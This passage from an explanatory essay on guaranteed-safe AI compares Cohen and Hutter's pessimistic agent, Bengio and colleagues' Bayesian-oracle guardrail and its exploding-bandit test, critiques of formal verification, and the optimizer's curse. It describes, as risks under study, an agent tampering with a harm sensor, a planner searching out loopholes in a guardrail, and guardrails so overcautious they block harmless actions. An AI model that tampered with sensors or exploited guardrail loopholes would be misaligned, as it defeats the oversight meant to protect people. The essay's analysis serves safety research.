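where w(E) is the prior weight of a "doomed" copy of the true world. The copy behaves exactly like the true world until E happens, after which the reward is zero forever. Until then the two models make the same predictions, so no observation can favour one over the other. If β is high enough, the doomed copy will probably stay in the set for the agent's whole life. Any action that causes E then has a worst-case reward of zero, so the agent does something else or hands over to the mentor.

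The designers don't have to describe E, or even think of it, as long as a program of limited complexity could recognize it. This is a big advantage over every uncertainty set that requires someone to list what might go wrong. But β has to be extremely close to 1. If the doomed copy has a prior weight of one in a million, keeping the risk below 1% requires β to be at least 99.999999%. With β at 95%, the bound is far above 1, so it guarantees nothing.

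The agent also treats good surprises like bad ones, since the first use of a new medicine or a new poison is equally unprecedented. It can still outperform its mentor by choosing the best of what it has seen. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor picks heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, and heads earns twice as much as tails. In the long run, the agent picks heads more than half the time.

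The theorems assume that the true world is on the agent's list. This would be a mild assumption if the list contained all computable models, but then nobody could do the calculations. Cohen and Hutter offer the agent as an ideal for practical methods to approximate. The results about reward also don't establish how long the agent takes to catch up with its mentor.

### A guardrail that checks every plausible theory

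*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that blocks dangerous actions by a separate agent. Suppose several theories fit the evidence and one of them is right, but we don't know which. A majority vote among the theories could miss a danger that only the right one predicts. The highest estimate of harm that any of them gives is a safe bound, because it can't be lower than the right theory's estimate. But some theories are much less plausible than others, and the guardrail leaves out the least plausible ones.

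To build the set, rank the theories by posterior weight and write P(n) for the weight of the nth. The plausible set contains the nth theory if

P(n) ≥ α × [P(1) + P(2) + … + P(n)]

With α = 1, the set contains only the top theory. A smaller α adds less likely theories, which makes the guardrail more cautious, as a larger β does for the pessimistic agent. The guardrail blocks an action if any theory in the set gives it a probability of harm above a threshold C.

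If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability of harm never exceeds the highest estimate in the set, for any action at any time. The proof uses the inverse of the true theory's weight, which doesn't rise on average as observations come in. Such a quantity has at most a probability δ of ever growing by a factor of 1/δ. The true theory's weight therefore stays above δ times its prior with probability at least 1 − δ. Because α is below that level, the true theory then stays in the set, and the highest estimate is at least as high as the true theory's estimate.

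The observations don't have to be independent, which is a big improvement on the sampling methods used to size other sets. But the true theory must be on the list with a positive prior weight, and the guardrail must calculate the weights correctly. The designer must also choose α without knowing which theory is true. If the true theory's prior weight might be as low as one in a million, 95% confidence requires α to be below one in 20 million. Any theory with a weight above that level could then block an action.

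### Three theories about one action

Suppose a guardrail has three theories about an untried chemical process. The first has a posterior weight of 90% and puts the probability of harm at 0.1%. The second has a weight of 9% and puts the probability at 1%. The third has a weight of 1% but puts the probability at 90%. The table shows how α or β changes the worst case.

| Theories in the set | Example of α | Example of β | Highest probability of harm |
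|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 20% | 80% | 0.1% |
| First and second | 5% | 95% | 1% |
| All three | 0.5% | 99.5% | 90% |

If the threshold C is 2%, the guardrail allows the process at α = 1.1% and blocks it at α = 1%. This small change in α multiplies the stated risk by 90 because it adds a theory with a very different prediction. In the heater example, by contrast, raising Γ by one unit added only 1 kW to the margin.

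The average over all three theories, weighted by plausibility, is about 1.1%, and about five sixths of it comes from the third theory. The average is slightly higher than the worst case over the first two, so planning for the worst case can be less cautious than averaging if the set omits such a theory. If the third theory's weight were 2%, the average would nearly double.

Whether planning for 90% is overcautious depends on the harm. If the weights are accurate, a company that ran 1,000 processes like this one would expect about 11 to cause harm. Blocking all 1,000 to prevent 11 spoiled batches would be absurd, but 11 gas leaks that each kill a town would be far too many.

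Bengio and colleagues also give a rule for independent observations from a fixed distribution. The rule multiplies each theory's weight by its probability of harm and uses the theory with the highest product. Here that is the third theory, so the rule puts the risk at 90%. With enough data, the rule never understates the true risk, but the theorem doesn't establish how much data is enough.

### The exploding bandit

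Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has ten features, each known to be present or absent. An unknown subset of the features adds to the reward, so there are 1,024 possible theories, all equally likely at the start. The reward for pulling an arm is the number of its features in that subset, plus random noise. If the reward exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the episode ends. Bengio and colleagues made the highest rewards dangerous to resemble a conflict between profit and safety.

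They ran 10,000 episodes of up to 25 steps. With α near zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α near 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. Values in between performed much like a guardrail that uses the average over all theories, sometimes doing worse on both reward and explosions and sometimes better on both.

The threshold C matters as well, because risks add up over an episode. A guardrail that used the true theory allowed almost no explosions when C was low enough, but many when C was 10%. If every action had a 10% chance of causing an explosion, 93% of full-length episodes would include at least one.

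For the theorem to give 95% confidence in this test, α would have to be below about 0.005%, and above about 0.1% the theorem guarantees nothing. With larger values of α, the set's highest estimate was still at least as high as the true risk much more often than the theorem guarantees, but this was because of the safer actions. For actions with a true risk of 50%, a guardrail with a large α usually underestimated the risk. A designer who checked only the overall success rate would miss this.

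These conditions favoured the method because the true theory was always one of the 1,024 listed theories and a computer could update all the weights exactly. Bengio and colleagues list several problems to solve before practical use, including how to estimate the weights for realistic theories and how to limit overcaution.

### When the true model is missing

Shrinking the uncertainty set for the heaters was fairly safe because independent errors partly cancel. Theories don't cancel in this way, because at most one of them is true. If a theory's weight of 1% is accurate, a guardrail that drops it has a 1% chance of dropping the true theory. The true theory may also never have been on the list.

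Bengio and colleagues illustrate this case with a fair coin and an observer who believes that it lands heads either 60% or 40% of the time (the argument works for any such pair). Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 60% theory by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. After 400 tosses, a lead of 20 heads or 20 tails is typical, which puts the odds at over 3,000 to 1 in favour of a false theory. As the tosses continue, the lead keeps switching between heads and tails, so the observer becomes almost certain of each false theory in turn, infinitely often.

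Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that models good enough for strong guarantees won't be available soon for the AI threats that matter most. His first example is the Perseverance rover. Engineers had verified its landing software, but their proof didn't cover the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis only about 20% of the risk comes from software. Biology is even harder to model. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of an unusually simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Dickson concludes that nobody will soon be able to prove that a new virus is harmless. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, likes formal verification but thinks that many papers claim too much for it.

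*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by one of the framework's developers, argues that a model has to be accurate but doesn't have to be exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be right without predicting the exact temperature. A simple model may also be good enough for its purpose. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs, and the robot beats most human players.

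This is a good answer for temperatures and other quantities that physics or engineering limits to a useful range. It is less convincing for Dickson's example of a chatbot that might spread misinformation, where the designer doesn't know which people to model. A set that included everything people might do with the chatbot's output would probably make the guarantee vacuous. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest starting with narrower claims, such as that a DNA synthesizer can't make any pathogen on a given list. That is much easier to prove, but the guarantee wouldn't cover a dangerous sequence missing from the list.

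Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if AI can carry out dangerous plans reliably, it must be possible to model the world accurately enough to verify AI. This doesn't seem to follow, because an attacker needs to predict the results of only one plan that works, whereas a verifier has to bound the results of every plan it approves.

The strongest defence of these proposals is that every way of making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. An auditor can then question the assumptions, but they may still be false. Suppose a company tests an AI's hacking skills and records the assumption that the test network is isolated. If someone has left the network connected to the internet, a proof that relies on this assumption doesn't guarantee that outside systems are safe.

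A monitor can catch some false assumptions by comparing observations with the model, and it can switch to a simpler backup controller if they disagree. The guarantee depends on the model, so the model is worth checking during operation, although some critics object that a real guarantee would make the monitor pointless. The monitor helps only if the error shows up in time and the backup can still prevent the harm. For example, switching off a few heaters can prevent an overload, but there may be no backup once a pathogen has left the laboratory.

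### Catastrophes that happen only once

Defenders can also reply that data will remove false theories, much as measurements narrowed the range for a spring's stiffness. Bengio and colleagues prove that if the true theory is on the list, its weight approaches 100% as independent observations from a fixed distribution accumulate.

In the chemical example, one harmless trial would cut the third theory's weight from 1% to about 0.1%, and the average risk from 1.1% to about 0.3%. One harmful trial would raise the third theory's weight to 83%. The trial is a very efficient way to test the theories if the harm is a spoiled batch. If the harm is a catastrophe, nobody should run the trial just to learn which theory is right, and too few catastrophes have happened to size the set by counting.

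Observations of safe actions rule out only theories that are wrong about safe actions. The pessimistic agent's doomed copies are the clearest example, because each one agrees with the true world until the event happens. A mentor could demonstrate safe behaviour for years without changing a copy's weight relative to the true model's. The safety theorem works for this reason, but it also means that more data won't make the agent willing to try something new and harmless.

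Bengio and colleagues describe a similar pair of theories. In one, the data record whether harm has occurred, and in the other, whether a sensor has reported harm. No observation can distinguish the two while the sensor works, but an agent that believed the second might tamper with the sensor. With a small enough α, both theories probably stay in the set. If the first theory counts tampering as harmful, the guardrail can then block the first attempt.

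Defenders can use scientific theory instead of counting catastrophes. Engineers didn't need to observe many meltdowns to know that a reactor without cooling will overheat. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest checking whether a learned set of models gives enough weight to models from the scientific literature, which is probably the best source of evidence about rare disasters. However, the weight of a theory then depends partly on expert judgement, and so does the value of α or β that would keep it in the set.

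### The optimizer's curse

An AI system that searches for good plans may find the cases its designers left out, even if it has no desire to cause harm. This differs from a drone flying in wind, where the gusts don't depend on which ones the designer left out.

Suppose a company compares 100 plans that would all earn the same profit. Its estimates are right on average, but their errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of £1 million. On average, the plan with the highest estimate will look about £2.5 million better than it is. With 10,000 plans, the figure is about £3.9 million. This happens because picking the highest estimate tends to pick a large overestimate, an effect decision analysts call the *optimizer's curse*.

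The same thing can happen with a set of world models. Suppose one in 10,000 of the plans a guardrail would approve is a loophole, meaning it is safe under every theory in the set but disastrous under the true theory, which the designers dropped. A planner that considers 100 approved plans has about a 1% chance of finding a loophole, while one that considers 100,000 will almost certainly find several. If the loopholes look more profitable than the other plans, perhaps because they skip an expensive precaution, the planner will choose one. In a test on randomly chosen approved plans, the guardrail would still be right about 99.99% of the time.

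Planning for the worst case is a partial remedy. If one theory overrates a plan, another theory in the set may rate it lower, and the planner uses the lower rating. But a theory dropped from the set can't lower a plan's rating. The search will also favour plans that every remaining theory overrates, and theories built from the same data may share mistakes, as language models do.

Proponents of these methods recognize the problem. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a measure of safety may stop working once a system optimizes for it, so a specification may have to be very accurate. They want specifications that a system can satisfy completely, which leaves it no reason to optimize further. This helps with the specification, but a system that maximizes profit within a safety limit will still search at the edge of that limit, as the solver did in PILOT4. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to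 stop an agent from learning to exploit loopholes in a guardrail's estimates of risk.

Cohen and Hutter's agent has the best protection against loopholes. If a plan would cause something unprecedented, the set includes a copy of a world model in which that event leads to zero reward. The plan's worst-case reward is then zero, however much reward the other models predict. This works only if β is high enough to keep that copy in the set, which also makes the agent reluctant to do anything new. Lowering β to make the agent more useful removes the copies with the least weight first. Under a prior that favours simple models, those are the copies for the events that are hardest to describe.
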